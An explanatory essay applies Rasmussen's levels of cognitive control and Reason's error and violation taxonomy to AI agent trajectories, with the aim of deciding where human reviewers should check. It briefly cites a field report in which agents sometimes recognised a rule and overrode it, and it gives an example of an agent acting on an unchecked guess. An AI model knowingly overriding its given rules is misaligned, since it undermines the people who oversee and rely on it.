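# Classifying the failures of autonomous AI agents by level of cognitive control, and what it implies for human oversight

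## What are the three levels of cognitive control, and which errors belong to each?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking software. Each run leaves a step-by-step record, called the trajectory, of messages, tool calls, their results and any visible reasoning. Human oversight means people watching an agent, approving or correcting what it does, or stopping it. A long run can have hundreds of steps and nobody reads them all, so someone has to decide which ones people should review.

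Pass-or-fail scores are a common measure of an agent's performance, but they are a poor guide to that decision. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and three runs fail. In the first, the agent finds the right order but enters the wrong order number in the refund form. In the second, it refuses a refund under the shop's thirty-day limit, although the product is under recall and the limit does not apply. In the third, the payment service returns an error that no instruction covers, and the agent guesses that the customer's account is closed and bases every later step on that guess. All three runs score zero, but an automatic comparison of two numbers would catch the first error, the second calls for a better list of exceptions, and the third probably needs a person to check the diagnosis before the agent acts on it. A pass can also mislead, since an agent may reach the right result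 by luck or by ignoring a rule.

Safety engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear plant operators. One of their answers was to sort errors by whether the person was acting on routine, following a known rule, or reasoning through something new. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed these three levels, and the British psychologist James Reason worked out which errors belong to each. Both were describing people, so the scheme may not apply to language models.

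### Rasmussen's three levels

Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, distinguished skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based performance. He worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. According to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, and he wanted to know how skilled operators take in information and how a control panel could help them do it. The study-guide publisher JoHo illustrates all three kinds of performance with driving, and this section applies that example to a commuter on her way to the office.

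For most of the trip she steers, changes gear and holds her speed at the skill-based level. Once she has decided to drive to work, she does these things smoothly and without conscious control, and she could not say exactly how she keeps the car in its lane. If she consciously intervenes at all, she makes only a general adjustment, such as taking more care because the road is slippery.

At a junction, another car approaches from a side road. She recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule, which is to give way if the other driver has priority. This is the rule-based level. The rule may come from her own experience, an instructor or the highway code, and she can state it, which she cannot do for the movements of steering. She need not think about her goal while she follows the rule, because recognising the situation is enough to bring it to mind.

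Then she finds the road closed, with no diversion signs, in a part of town she does not know. No stored rule fits, so she has to spell out her goal (the office, by nine), form a rough idea of how the streets connect, and test possible routes against the goal, either in her head or by trying them. Rasmussen called this the knowledge-based level. The name can mislead, because she works at this level when she lacks ready-made know-how and must build a plan from whatever general understanding she has.

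People leave routine when they notice a problem, and they have to reason afresh when no rule fits it. Practice reverses this movement, shifting performance from the knowledge-based towards the skill-based level as expertise grows, according to Duke University's *Human Performance*. Rasmussen pointed to the psychologist Paul Fitts, who had described learning a skill as passing from a cognitive phase through an associative one to an autonomous one. A learner driver, for example, still has to think about the clutch. The level of a task therefore depends on who is doing it and how often they have done it before.

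Rasmussen wrote that the boundary between skill and rule is "not quite distinct" and depends on the person's training and attention. The levels also operate at the same time. For example, a commuter replanning her route still steers and gives way.

Each level uses information differently, which Rasmussen illustrated with a single flowmeter on a control panel. An operator holding the flow at a set point treats the needle as a *signal*, a quantity to track continuously while adjusting the flow. The needle becomes a *sign* when the operator reads it as a cue for a stored rule. With the valve closed, for example, one position means that all is well and another means that the meter needs recalibrating. If the needle is still in the wrong place after recalibration, no stored rule applies. The operator then has to treat the reading as a *symbol*, a fact about how pipe, valve and meter work together,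 and may infer a leak. Whether the operator treats the needle as a signal, sign or symbol depends on the operator's intentions and expectations.

### Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System

Reason became interested in errors in the early 1970s, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, retells the story and gives Reason's working definition of an error as an occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has therefore made no error. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has still played the shot incorrectly, though a pass-or-fail score would count it as a pass.

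Under that definition, a plan can fail in two ways. The plan may be sound, but the person carries it out wrongly (a slip) or forgets a step, an instruction or the goal itself (a lapse). Or the person may do exactly what they planned, but the plan was wrong (a mistake).

This division turned out to be too coarse, as an accident at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in 1979 illustrates. King Saud University's *Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, describes the accident. An operator meant to close two pump discharge valves but inadvertently closed two more, a slip that shut off natural circulation to the core area. Operators then took the water level in the annulus, the outer part of the reactor vessel, for the level inside the shroud around the core. The two levels are usually the same, but the closed valves had made them differ.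 An alarm for low water level sounded three minutes into the event, but the operators did not discover their error until half an hour in. Their misreading was a mistake, because they misjudged the state of the plant and acted on that misjudgement. It also resembled a slip, because it came from a habit that had always served them well. Reason therefore borrowed Rasmussen's levels and split mistakes in two, so that his categories became skill-based slips and lapses, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes.

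The Generic Error-Modelling System, or GEMS, puts the three levels into a sequence. It begins with routine action, which a person carries out largely automatically, with occasional attentional checks on progress. In *GEMS*, a page of teaching notes, Johnson says each check asks whether the actions are going according to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. Slips and lapses mostly happen when the person omits a check at a point where the routine could branch, but a check at the wrong moment can also cause them. Someone who stops in the middle of an automatic sequence to ask "where was I?" may get the answer wrong, and then repeat or skip a step.

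If a check reveals a problem, people first try to solve it with rules. They prefer matching patterns to calculating, so they compare the local signs with situations they know. The rules come in linked if-then pairs, where the first links the signs to a state of the system and the second links that state to a remedy. The person applies the remedy, checks again and, if the problem persists, tries another rule.

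The person turns to fresh reasoning only after several rounds have failed. Control then depends on feedback. The person sets a local goal, acts, sees whether the action worked and adjusts, whereas skills and rules run forward from stored patterns that have succeeded before.

The order matters because people can spend too long searching for a rule that fits. During the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a relief valve stuck open while the control panel showed only that its switch was set to "closed". No written procedure covered what was happening. An operator later told Congress that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", which Rasmussen quotes as an example of how hard it is to stop searching for a rule that does not exist.

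### What typically goes wrong at each level

The characteristic error in routine work is to carry out a habitual action in place of a similar intended one, because attention has wandered to a worry or a distraction. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls these errors strong habit intrusions and puts them at roughly 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. They are most likely when a new goal or changed circumstances require a departure from routine. In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and sheared its top off under a low railway bridge, killing six people. He knew the height of the bus, and his driving was competent for his usual vehicle, but he told the inquest that he had not been thinking of the bus as a double-decker.

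Lapses are harder to see because the only sign of one is a missing step. Reason lists four stages at which a step can be lost: the person never includes it in the plan, forgets the intention before it is time to act, leaves the step out while acting, or fails to notice at a later check that it is missing. A missing step in a record is therefore not enough to identify the kind of error, because the omission is a mistake rather than a lapse if the plan never included the step.

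Reason describes three forms of rule-based mistake. A person can misapply a good rule, as when a family doctor in the middle of a flu epidemic sees a feverish child, diagnoses flu and misses meningitis. The rule is strong because it has probably worked for every patient that week, and the few signs against it are easy to miss among the many in its favour. A person can also apply a bad rule. The technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Lastly, a person can fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure, though Reason allows that this can be both an error and a violation.

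At the knowledge-based level, the person has an incomplete picture of the problem and limited capacity to improve it. Attention holds only a few elements at a time, as Rasmussen observed, so people treat a net of interacting causes as a single chain, and they seldom backtrack or develop a second line of thought. Reason's catalogue of failures includes overconfidence, neglect of whatever is out of sight, and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the current theory. Our commuter might decide at the first barrier that the bridge is shut, take every queue of traffic as proof, and turn back without checking. Reason also lists "thematic vagabonding", flitting between issues without settling any, and "encysting", lingering over one detail while neglecting the larger problem. Errors at this level come partly from learning, since trial and error is often the only way to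 proceed in a truly new situation.

The levels can usefully be distinguished by whether the person knew of or expected the change in the situation that led to the error. *Human Error* (2005), a web summary of Reason's 1990 book, reproduces a table that compares them this way. In a skill-based error, the person knew of the change but did not recall it at the right moment, like the bus driver. In a rule-based mistake, people had anticipated that kind of change but could not know when it would come. For example, every doctor learns that a fever may be meningitis. In a knowledge-based mistake, nobody had prepared for the change at all. The table also compares how often people err at each level and how readily they notice their errors, and evidence can test both comparisons.

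Reason attributes nearly all of these errors to what he calls under-specification. When people lack the attention, memory or information to perform a task correctly, their minds fill the gap with a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the general context. This response is usually a sensible guess. Because the mind fills gaps this way, errors are far from random, and someone who knows the habits and rules involved can often predict what form they will take.

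### Violations

A driver who misses the sign for a lower speed limit and doesn't slow down has made an error. If she sees the sign and still doesn't slow down, she has committed a violation, which is a knowing departure from a rule or instruction. It is a violation whatever her motive, and violations are rarely malicious. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), Reason traces his interest in the distinction to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. An operator there let the reactor's power fall too low, which was a slip. The operators then deliberately departed from safe operating procedures to finish an electrical test. No account of slips and mistakes could explain that choice, because the explanation had to consider motives, the organisation and the rules themselves.

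Reason sorts violations into four main kinds and gives each a usual level. *Routine* violations, at the skill-based level, are corner-cutting that has become part of a person's skilled habits. He compares them to the muddy track that walkers make across the grass of a city park when they ignore the architect's paths. They arise where procedures are clumsy and people are rarely punished for breaking them or rewarded for following them. *Optimising* violations are also skill-based and serve some goal besides the task, as when a driver speeds for pleasure or a bored ship's officer passes too close to another vessel to show off his handling.

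*Necessary* or *situational* violations occur at the rule-based level, when the job cannot be done within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so shunters had to stay between the wagons to join them. Reason attributes such violations to organisations adding a prohibition after each accident, which shrinks the range of permitted actions but not the range of actions the work demands. On this view, violations can come from over-specified rules, whereas errors come from under-specified thinking. People who break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier, and the violation becomes routine.

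*Exceptional* violations occur at the knowledge-based level, in circumstances that are new or that a person has met only in training. In one of Reason's two examples, the Chernobyl operators shut down one safety system after another, apparently without understanding the basic physics of their reactor. In the other, which has happened more than once, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one of them jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. His colleague, though trained to stay out and radio for help, jumps in after him and is overcome too.

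Compliance is not always safe, however. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in 1988, the emergency procedure sent the crew to the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. Some divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down towards the sea survived. Reason calls the divers' action a correct violation and going to the galley mistaken compliance. He uses "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention, for cases like Chernobyl, where the rule was good and the decision to break it was wrong. When no rule covers the situation, he calls the response improvisation, which may turn out well or badly. He also doubts that the violation itself usually causes the harm. Driving at 100 miles an hour, for example, need not injure anybody, but it leaves very little room for the next misjudgement of distance.

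### Level and severity

A level describes how an action was guided, not how bad the result will be, which depends mostly on the surroundings. Reason complains that managers, journalists and lawyers expect a terrible outcome to have been caused by a monumental blunder, when the cause may have been a common absent-minded slip. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed. A similar slip at Chernobyl helped to destroy a reactor, though it would not have done so without the other things that had gone wrong.

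Reason accordingly grades outcomes on a separate scale. It rises from "free lessons" (unsafe acts that happened to do no harm) through exceedances (performance that strays towards the edge of safe limits) and incidents (close calls serious enough to report) to accidents. An error from any level can lead to any of these outcomes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives the full dose of an antibiotic to a patient with kidney disease, unaware that the disease calls for a lower one, has made a knowledge-based mistake. Both errors could result in a dangerous overdose, or be caught by a pharmacist who reads the prescription.

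## Did the levels predict where people err and whether they notice?

Reason's comparison of the levels predicts that errors in routine work will outnumber other errors, although any single routine action rarely goes wrong. It also predicts that people will catch a larger share of their own slips than of their own mistakes. Both predictions matter for deciding where to put human checkers, because checking helps most where errors are likely and whoever makes them is unlikely to notice. Studies of people support the first prediction fairly well. The second held up better in the laboratory than in aircraft.

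### Error counts and error rates

Reason averaged the results of several earlier studies in his 1990 book. According to SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, 61 per cent of errors were at the skill-based level, 27 per cent at the rule-based level and 11 per cent at the knowledge-based level.

These are shares of all errors, so they do not show how often each kind of work goes wrong. Suppose that in one month a plant operator carries out 10,000 routine actions, applies a rule 500 times and reasons through 50 new problems, making 61, 27 and 11 errors respectively. Her error rate is then 0.6 per cent for routine actions, 5.4 per cent for applying rules and 22 per cent for new problems. The numbers of actions are hypothetical, but SKYbrary describes the same pattern, in which routine work produces the most errors but has the lowest error rate.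 The argument for it rests on how much of what people do is routine, not on a count of opportunities for error, which would be hard to make because a minute of steering could be one action or a hundred.

Field data show a similar order. In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) coded 245 incidents that airline crews had reported confidentially to a US safety database. She classed 76 per cent of the errors as skill-based, 14 per cent as rule-based and 10 per cent as knowledge-based.

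The coding in her study also departs from Reason's scheme, which puts all mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Two researchers read every report and settled disagreements by discussion, but they assigned the type of error and the level separately. They found 94 mistakes but placed only 59 errors at those two levels, so they must have coded at least 35 mistakes as skill-based. Moving those 35 would cut the skill-based share of errors from 76 to 61 per cent. Skill-based errors would still be the largest group, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how coders apply the definitions.

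The types differed in their causes, much as Reason's theory predicts. Inattention contributed to 89 per cent of lapses and 80 per cent of slips, but only 39 per cent of mistakes. However, the coders judged both the type and the cause from the same narrative, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

### Noticing one's own errors

SKYbrary also reports that people noticed, on average, 86 per cent of their own skill-based errors (range 75 to 95), 73 per cent of their rule-based errors (50 to 90) and 70 per cent of their knowledge-based errors (50 to 80). These ranges overlap a good deal.

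The levels differ more in how many errors people corrected than in how many they noticed. People noticed and corrected about 70 per cent of skill-based errors, 50 per cent of rule-based errors and 25 per cent of knowledge-based errors. Dividing these figures by the detection rates suggests that people corrected about four in five of the skill-based errors they noticed, but little more than a third of the knowledge-based ones. Someone reasoning through a new problem may see that their answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

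Skill-based errors remain the largest group even after correction. If 100 errors were split in Reason's proportions, people would leave about 40 uncorrected: roughly 18 skill-based, 14 rule-based and 8 knowledge-based.

Feedback explains much of why people notice some errors more readily than others. If an operator presses the wrong button, the machine usually does something she didn't intend, but if she misdiagnoses the fault and presses the button her diagnosis calls for, it does what she intended. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason adds that people often cannot tell what the ideal plan would have been, so a mistake can stay open to debate even after someone has spotted it.

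Alexander traces the 86 per cent average to studies by Allwood, by Bagnara and colleagues, and by Rizzo and colleagues. Allwood asked sixteen people to think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. They noticed 87 per cent of their errors in carrying out a method, but only 52 per cent of those in choosing one.

Rizzo's team had sixteen people work with a database and recorded 1,277 errors, of which the participants noticed 1,097. In one condition, where the complexity of the task varied, participants missed 16 per cent of slips and lapses, 14 per cent of rule-based mistakes and 18 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes, so the level made almost no difference. In the other, where they looked for a different item in the same record at each session, they missed 5, 6 and 32 per cent respectively. The level predicted how people noticed errors better than whether they noticed them. They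 recognised most slips suddenly, without a deliberate check, but usually discovered knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd.

Alexander objects that the 86 per cent average combines slips with lapses, which are harder to see, and so does not show whether people catch both equally well.

Work outside the laboratory can provide much less feedback. She summarises a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were omitted doses. The investigators estimated that staff made about 51,000 such errors in a year and filed 36 reports. The study did not sort errors by level, but it shows that people do not detect a high proportion of their own errors in every setting. The nurses' procedure had no cross-check, and staff could attribute a patient's poor response to the illness.

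Contrary to the expected order, Alexander found that pilots caught 50 per cent of their own knowledge-based errors, 19 per cent of skill-based errors and 10 per cent of rule-based errors. Air traffic controllers caught most of the pilots' skill-based and rule-based errors. She suggests that pilots applying a familiar rule feel sure of it and do not look for contrary evidence, whereas pilots working by trial and error are uncertain and check.

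That explanation is plausible, but the sample had only 24 knowledge-based errors and was skewed by which incidents pilots report. They tend to report an incident when a controller has seen them break a limit, because reporting can protect them from a penalty. A pilot who dials in the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report, so the database leaves out many of the slips that pilots catch quickly and can't be used to estimate how often they notice their errors in general.

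### A response-time curve for each level

Human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to err in a task, put the levels to a more exact use. In 1984 Hannaman and colleagues proposed the Human Cognitive Reliability correlation, or HCR, for emergencies in which a nuclear plant's crew must act before a deadline. It gives each level its own curve for the chance that the crew has not yet responded:

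P(t) = exp( −[ (t/T − γ) / η ]^β )

P(t) is the probability that a crew has not responded by time t, and T is the median response time across crews. The constants γ, η and β depend on the level. The delay γ is the fraction of the median response time that passes before anyone responds (until then, P is 1). The scale η stretches or compresses the curve, and the shape β determines how steeply it falls.

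The analyst first adjusts the median for working conditions:

T = T₀ × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃)

T₀ is the median response time under standard conditions, taken from simulator runs, interviews or expert judgement. K₁ stands for the crew's experience, K₂ for stress and K₃ for the quality of the control panel. A positive K lengthens the response time and a negative K shortens it.

In a standard worked example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew must shut it down by hand within 79 seconds. The crew's median response time under standard conditions is 25 seconds, with 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. The crew is well trained and the panel is good, so K₁ and K₃ are zero, but a potential emergency sets K₂ at 0.28. The adjusted median is 25 × 1.28 = 32 seconds, and t/T is 79/32, or about 2.47.

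The example treats the task as skill-based because crews practise it. The table also gives the results for the other two levels, with the same median and deadline.

| Level | γ | η | β | Chance of no response by 79 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.3% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 6.2% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 12.6% |

At the median response time, where t/T equals 1, the chance of no response should be 50 per cent, and all three sets of constants give that figure to within a tenth of a percentage point. The curves differ in how widely response times spread around the median. Skill-based response times cluster near it, while knowledge-based ones have a long tail, with some crews still working on the problem when time runs out.

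Changing only the level multiplies the estimated risk by about 43. If the deadline were three times the median time, the factor would be about 240. A new problem would normally also have a longer median time, which widens the gap further. Doubling the median to 64 seconds, for example, would raise the knowledge-based estimate from 12.6 to 39 per cent. An analyst who picks the wrong level can therefore badly misjudge the risk, and the method's rules for choosing a level do not cover every case.

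The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for electricity companies, tested the idea with operators in simulators. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, found the basic hypotheses of the correlation only "partially valid" and called for more work. That is weak support for a method whose results depend so strongly on the level. The successor method, HCR/ORE, named partly after these operator reliability experiments, still uses a response-time curve but sorts tasks by how the cue and the required response relate in time instead of by Rasmussen's levels.

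The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published the conclusions of a later international study that compared the predictions of several human reliability methods with the performance of real crews in simulators. The study tested each method as a whole, so a method's success or failure would not show what the levels contributed.

HCR estimates only whether a crew will respond in time. It leaves out crews that misdiagnose the fault or break a rule, and it uses the same curve for a crew that never notices the alarm as for one that notices but acts slowly. Even a well-confirmed curve would therefore not show that the levels predict which errors people make.

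### Levels in accident records

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann adapted Reason's ideas into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which accident investigators use. It has four tiers: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions such as fatigue, and unsafe acts. Investigators divide unsafe acts into skill-based errors, decision errors, perceptual errors and violations. Decision errors include misapplied procedures, poor choices and failed problem-solving. The main categories therefore combine rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes, so totals for decision errors cannot show whether the two follow different patterns.

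Skill-based errors were again the most common type in general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying. Wiegmann's research found them in nearly 80 per cent of the accidents that involved pilot error, followed by decision errors and then routine violations. Darby (2012) also found that skill-based errors were more common than decision errors in 97 Alaskan accidents between 2004 and 2009, all of which killed or seriously injured someone.

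However, the Alaskan accidents that involved violations were the deadliest. This fits Reason's view that a violation leaves less room for the next error. But pilots may break rules most often on flights that were already dangerous, such as those in bad weather, so the finding does not show that breaking a rule caused the deaths. The sample also leaves out accidents with minor or no injuries, so it cannot show how often a violation leads to serious harm.

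In US Navy and Marine Corps accidents, by contrast, mistakes were the most common type of error. Wiegmann and Shappell, whose work Alexander summarises, applied Reason's categories to these accidents and found that mistakes were involved in 57.9 per cent of major accidents and 54.9 per cent of minor ones. The small gap suggests that whether an error was a mistake is a poor guide to how much damage it did. The difference from general aviation could be due to the kind of flying or the coding scheme, since an error coded as a mistake under one scheme may be coded as a failure of skill under another.

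Such comparisons are useful only if different coders agree. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wiegmann and Shappell obtained 0.935 when they applied a scheme close to Rasmussen's to accident records. A study of anaesthetists that used the three levels obtained 0.71 in simulators but only 0.49 in real working conditions. Accident records may be easier to code because an investigator has already written an account of what happened and why. Coders watching ordinary work have to infer what the person was thinking, and many situations are only partly familiar.

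### The hindsight objection

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people and machines work together, object to treating "human error" as a cause. In a definition that Alexander quotes, Woods and colleagues describe an error as performance that seems, in retrospect, so clearly substandard that the practitioner should have recognised it at the time. The person making that judgement knows the outcome, which the practitioner did not know when acting. Observers who call an action an error after a crash might have called it good judgement if the flight had landed safely.

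Hollnagel's review of incident surveys from 1960 to 1990 gives some reason for doubt, because estimates of the share of incidents due to human error ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. Part of the spread comes from what the investigators chose to count, since the surveys covered different industries and some included errors in design and maintenance as well as operation. Changes in technology over the thirty years are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

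The label also affects what organisations do next. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people who see erratic individuals as the cause call for removing them, retraining their colleagues, urging everyone to try harder and adding procedures or automation. Researchers who study the system around those individuals reach different conclusions.

Two of Alexander's cases illustrate the difficulty. One captain waited for automated height callouts before raising the nose to land, unaware that the system skips them when the aircraft descends too fast, and landed very hard. Alexander coded this error as rule-based because he had applied a good rule in the wrong conditions. Another captain broke off an approach without knowing that the automatic throttle would disconnect, and the aircraft flew too fast. She coded this error as knowledge-based because the situation was new to him. Both codes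 follow Reason's definitions, but each captain lacked a fact about the automation. An investigator who asked why those facts were not obvious in the cockpit might recommend the same kind of remedy in both cases.

Reason shared part of this concern. In an article for doctors, also called *Human Error*, he contrasted a "person approach", which traces unsafe acts to forgetfulness or inattention in front-line staff, with a "system approach", and argued that each leads to a different way of managing errors. Reviews in ergonomics have since shifted towards the system approach. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021) places the older error models alongside methods that analyse whole systems, though it acknowledges that the simplicity of the term "human error" can be "a blessing".

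The argument for classifying errors is that it helps people choose remedies. *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues, 2005) used a fine-grained HFACS analysis for that purpose. The outcome alone is a poor guide to the remedy. The 88 flights in Alexander's data all strayed from their assigned altitude, but 19 per cent did so because of a slip, 48 per cent because of a lapse and 33 per cent because of a mistake. A clearer altitude dial might prevent some of the slips but would not help a pilot who had misunderstood the controller.

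Classifying errors can also draw attention to working conditions. Among the skill-based errors that Alexander linked to inattention, interruptions by cabin crew and others contributed to 20 lapses and no slips. She proposed stricter limits on cockpit distractions, a remedy that doesn't blame the pilot.

Hollnagel and Woods's objection therefore applies most to investigators who stop once they have named the error. HFACS has categories for supervisors and organisations, but in earlier research the causes typically fell only in its two lowest tiers, unsafe acts and their preconditions. If accident reports contain little about managers and designers, coding the reports more carefully will not supply the missing information.

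## Can an agent's trajectory be coded by level?

A trajectory is in one respect a better record than an accident report, because software writes it while the agent works, whereas an investigator writes the report knowing how the flight ended. Even so, no published study appears to have classified the errors in a large set of agent trajectories as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based.

Researchers have used Reason's scheme for related purposes. *OntoPret* (2025) draws on it to help machines interpret people, so that a machine could tell a worker's slip from a deliberate shortcut. *A Hierarchical Error Framework for Reliable Automated Coding in Communication Research* (2025) cites the three levels but sorts the errors that AI systems make when labelling texts into different layers: knowledge, reasoning and complexity.

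Some studies of trajectories use categories that overlap with Reason's. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) followed people and language models through ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It coded both groups for unintended inputs, which are slips, and for false beliefs about how a game works and plans that miss their goal, which are both close to mistakes. But because the games come without instructions, they offer little help in separating rule-based mistakes from knowledge-based ones.

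### Defining "routine" from the outside

A commuter steers with little conscious attention but has to think when she replans her route. A language model, by contrast, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs the same sequence of calculations for each, whether the agent is listing the files in a folder or diagnosing a fault that nobody has described before. A model that reasons before acting just writes more tokens first. The network may handle familiar and unfamiliar problems differently inside, but a trajectory does not show that.

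Coders therefore have to define "routine" by something they can observe, such as how common the task is, whether a written procedure covers it, how much visible reasoning comes before the step, or how similarly the agent behaves when it repeats the task.

Task frequency comes closest to Rasmussen's idea, since practice makes an action routine for a person. A model's counterpart to practice is its training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. In *TALES* (2025), a suite of text adventure games for testing agents, whether a wasteful move counts as a strategic failure depends on what the model already knew, and part of that knowledge comes from training that nobody can directly audit. A common task can also contain an uncommon detail, as it did for the Welsh driver, who drove buses routinely but was not used to driving a double-decker on that route.

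A written procedure is easier to check, because a coder can search the agent's instructions and the documents it opened. But models also learn rules in training, such as running the tests after changing a program, and these may not appear in the record. Even when a rule is present, the agent may not have used it. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a field report from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen specialised AI agents, covers roughly 1,900 failures. AI systems sorted them by whether the relevant rule was missing, present without the context that would trigger it, present but unrecognised, or recognised and overridden. The rule was nearly always present, but the transcripts often could not show whether the agent had failed to recognise it or had recognised it and done something else, which is the difference between an error and a violation.

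Software can measure the length of an agent's visible reasoning, but length is an unreliable sign of the level of control. An agent may write a paragraph before opening a file and nothing before a risky guess, which would make the routine step look knowledge-based and the guess look skill-based. Users and developers can also often adjust how much a model reasons, and some products show only a summary. If coders used length to compare two models, they might mostly be measuring how much text each one writes.

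Repeated runs provide a more independent test, because a routine action should come out much the same each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured several kinds of consistency by running each task more than once. For outcomes, they used

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. If four runs out of five succeed, p is 0.8 and the task scores 0.36. If all five fail, it scores a perfect 1, because the agent is completely consistent.

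Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions in each pair of runs. For one measure, they counted the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, edits it and tests it in one run, but opens the file before searching in another. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four actions, so the pair scores 0.5. Another measure ignores order and compares only how often each type of action occurs, so this pair gets a perfect score. They also scored how much cost and running time vary. If the standard deviation averages half the mean, the score is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

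Consistency is also an imperfect marker of routine. An agent that misdiagnoses a new fault the same way every time will look as if it is following a habit, and one with several equally good ways of doing a routine job will look inconsistent. The model's randomness setting also affects the score. These measures apply to whole tasks, so a coder who wants to classify one step would have to restart the agent many times from the same point in the run.

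Of the four markers, the written procedure is the best one to use as the main marker, because two coders can examine the same text and argue about whether it applies. Restarted runs can then help with doubtful cases. Under this definition, a level describes the guidance available to the agent and what the agent did with it. This definition doesn't assume that the model has a separate mental process for each level.

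Even a marker that coders apply reliably might not predict errors. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that people err mostly at the edges of their knowledge, whereas a language model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. If agents err as often on familiar work as on unfamiliar work, the levels are much less useful for deciding what to check. But Schneier and Sanders gave examples rather than error counts, and they were describing the models of early 2025. They also noted that models tend to guess familiar place names, such as "America", when asked about more exotic locations. This resembles Reason's under-specification, in which the mind fills a gap with a frequent response. Researchers could test the objection by coding trajectories and comparing error rates on steps with and without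 an applicable procedure.

### What existing schemes offer

The levels are easier to apply to conventional automation, because an analyst can read the program and see which rule it follows. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) treats an autopilot's continuous adjustments as skill-based and MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, as rule-based. The original version of MCAS pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if a sensor showed it was too high while the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It repeated this for as long as those conditions held.

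In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, a faulty sensor's reading met the first condition. A person watching that sensor would have seen it indicate a stall from the start of an otherwise normal climb and concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS could not make that inference, which is knowledge-based. Van Paassen and colleagues concluded that analysts need only the skill and rule levels for current AI, because it is not really aware of its context and goals.

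That conclusion rested partly on descriptions of self-driving systems, and it does not apply well to today's language-model agents. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, coders had to distinguish actions that pursued a goal from those that gathered information about how the game worked. An agent that tests its own explanation of a fault is doing what Rasmussen classed as knowledge-based work, whether or not it is aware of anything.

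Their four classes of failure are still useful because two of them have no counterpart in Reason's levels. Basic failures, such as a broken sensor, correspond to skill-based errors. Design failures, in which the automation works as programmed in a situation its designers did not foresee, correspond to rule-based ones. The other two are coordination failures, which leave people unable to see, understand or control what the automation is doing, and systemic failures, which come from several functions interacting. A coder who uses only Reason's levels could therefore blame an agent for trouble that began elsewhere.

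*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classifies an agent's errors by four functions instead of by level. In its example, an agent adding payments to a web application may overlook part of the existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscriptions require recurring bills (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling as it writes the program (action execution).

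Each of these functions can fail at any level. An agent can overlook an input, for example, while following a habit, applying a rule or investigating something new. Ezell and colleagues borrow from psychology but define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour. They do not assume that agents have human-like minds or that the four functions match what happens inside a model. A coder using Reason's terms needs the same caution. Saying that an agent "forgot" an instruction should mean only that it took up the instruction earlier and later acted as if it were absent.

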